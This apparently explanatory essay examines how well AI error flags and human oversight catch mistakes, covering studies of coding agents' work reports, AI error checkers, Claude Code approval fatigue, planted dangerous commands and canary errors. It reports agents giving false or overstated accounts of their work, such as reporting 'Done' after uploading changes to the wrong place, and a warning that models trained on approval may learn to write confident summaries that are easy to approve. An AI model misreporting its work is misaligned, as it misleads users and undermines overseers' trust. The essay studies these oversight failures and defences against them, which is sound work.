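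In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged such a claim, the agent had usually overstated its success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

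The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work. In one version, they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, the same model worked through the kinds of false claim they had identified earlier. The counts below are calculated from their published rates for 2,356 claims, about 484 of which were false or unsupported.

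| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 367 | 463 |
| Correct flags | 289 | 421 |
| Precision | 79% | 91% |
| Recall | 60% | 87% |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is wrong | 9.8% | 3.3% |

A better procedure improved both precision and recall, so developers don't always have to trade one for the other. But someone who only checked the flagged claims might not notice that one system had left three times as many false claims unflagged.

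In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a similar checker for published AI research, using OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, and a second tried to remove false flags. The researchers reviewed 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

They could not measure recall in the same way, because nobody knew how many mistakes the papers contained. Instead they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of these on average. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

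### Why recall on known errors can mislead

To measure recall, researchers need a list of errors, which can only include errors that someone planted or found. A planted error often contradicts the correct text around it, whereas an author's genuine error may run through the whole paper, and the author and reviewers have already missed it.

The same problem arises when people compile the list by searching. Suppose a document contains 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. An AI system flags 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 56%. The people compiling the list find 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones.

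| | Errors | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the list | 66 | 46 | 69% |
| Errors missing from the list | 34 | 10 | 31% |
| All errors | 100 | 56 | 56% |

The published figure would be 69%, but the system flags only 31% of the errors that people missed, which are the ones they most need its help with.

Recall on planted errors is an even weaker guide when a system checks its own work, because planted errors come from someone else and so do not reflect the gaps in the system's own knowledge. However, Yang and colleagues found that recall on naturally occurring errors was still 60% with the simple question. Their list of errors may be incomplete, though, and they left out claims that the records could not confirm or refute.

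Subject to those limits, the measurements can go into the break-even formula from the theory of flags. The last column assumes, as before, that a reviewer finds 70% of errors when none are flagged and 95% of flagged errors.

| Flags | Precision | Recall | Detection of unflagged errors at which the flags stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' admissions of unopened files (Smyth and colleagues) | not measured | 20% | 0.64 |
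| GPT-6 Astra, simple question (Yang and colleagues) | 79% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Checker of published papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 83% | 60% | 0.33 |
| FaithDetector (Yang and colleagues) | 91% | 87% | none |
| Confessions of hallucination (*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*) | about 78% | about 93% | none |

A small loss of vigilance would therefore cancel the benefit of agents' spontaneous admissions, but even a complete loss would not cancel the benefit of the last two systems. The digit experiment tested precisions of 75% and 95%, and all the measured precisions fall between those values, so its results can't be used to predict whether these flags would make people trust unflagged output.

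### How often people approve, and how often they interrupt

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

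A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands without checking them. If 97% of commands are harmless, a user who examines every one carefully will also approve 97%. A log records the click but not whether the user read the command. Users may also reject plans more often than commands because they prefer to do the task differently, even when nothing is wrong with the plan.

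Experienced users give up many of these checks altogether. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its logs found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

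Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as experienced users stopped approving each step, even if they watched less closely. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

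The agent stops to ask more often than users stop it. On the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often, according to a summary of the study posted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval. The logs do not show how often it should have stopped but didn't, so a user could be mistaken in concluding that it will ask whenever something is wrong.

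### Dangerous commands that testers approved

Because approvals are ambiguous, Anthropic planted a request that nobody should approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the reviewer's decline in Turan's simulation, although the testers who get through the most requests may be those who click quickly.

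Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The published counts show how far the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They could not see the check's decisions, so the difference can't be due to testers trusting commands because the check allowed them. The commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise. This is evidence, based on only six rejections, that people and the system miss the same errors, which is the unfavorable case.

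In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default. The check blocks commands that look risky, and the agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. Other commands run without a prompt, so most actions now reach users as unflagged items. On these figures, users are much safer than when they had to approve everything, since the check blocked 89% of the planted commands. They would rarely catch the other 11% even if they reviewed them, and they are now seldom prompted to do so.

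Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. The testers may also have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

### Why people check, and what they leave unsaid

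People describe themselves as more careful than those testers were. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said "always". A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, most often through a search engine.

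Their reasons included doubts about AI, the importance of the task and fear of embarrassment. Some who didn't check said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. Others told Kelley and colleagues that they had checked at first but felt less need to after using AI for a while, and one had become "more trusting of its responses".

About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. In effect, they flag possible errors themselves, and Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when the remaining errors are hard to spot. The survey did not cover output in which the AI had flagged some points as uncertain. It also relied on self-reports, and models have improved a lot since then.

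Respondents to the survey liked warnings that advised them to double-check results but disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. Some wanted to know how often the AI was wrong and in which subjects. A figure for the share of errors it leaves unflagged would be similar information.

Conversation logs are another source of evidence, though they too record only what people do on screen. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model detected some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common pattern, which the researchers call the confidence trap, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

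Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that had no overt sign. In the most common pattern, the user left, and may have done so after noticing the error and giving up. Most of the conversations also consisted of a single request and answer, with no later message in which the user could complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign.

Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, and the great majority of their failures were again invisible. But each test was a single request with no reply from the user, so it provides little evidence about whether people would notice the newer models' mistakes.

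### Planting errors to test reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. People who approve long series of mostly sound actions lose practice at the task and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong. The argument builds on the "irony of automation" that psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

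Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further. The paper is an argument, not an experiment, and draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation and from people's accounts of their own work. A critic could reply that users will adapt, as they did with search engines. The paper's answer is that a search engine only returns pages to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to follow as they happen.

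Their remedies include tracking how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent. Review time would at least distinguish a one-second approval from a one-minute one, though a person can spend a minute on a page without reading it. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent has improved.

Planted errors avoid that ambiguity, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors, which they call canaries, into an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to do well on the measure instead of pursuing the goal.

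An organisation could test whether flags make reviewers less careful by planting the same errors in unflagged text for all reviewers and showing only half of them the flags elsewhere in the document.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted errors in the unflagged text, along with 12 real errors. She seems to catch 40%, so the text probably had about 30 real errors, of which 18 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which would put the original number of real errors between about 20 and 55.

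The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An organisation could make that more likely by reusing errors that the AI system failed to flag and someone later found, although the test would still leave out errors that nobody has found. Reviewers who know about the test may search unflagged text more carefully. This helps in daily work but makes the results a poor guide to how they behave without the test. Unlike Anthropic's harmless commands, a false date planted in a real report does damage if nobody removes it.
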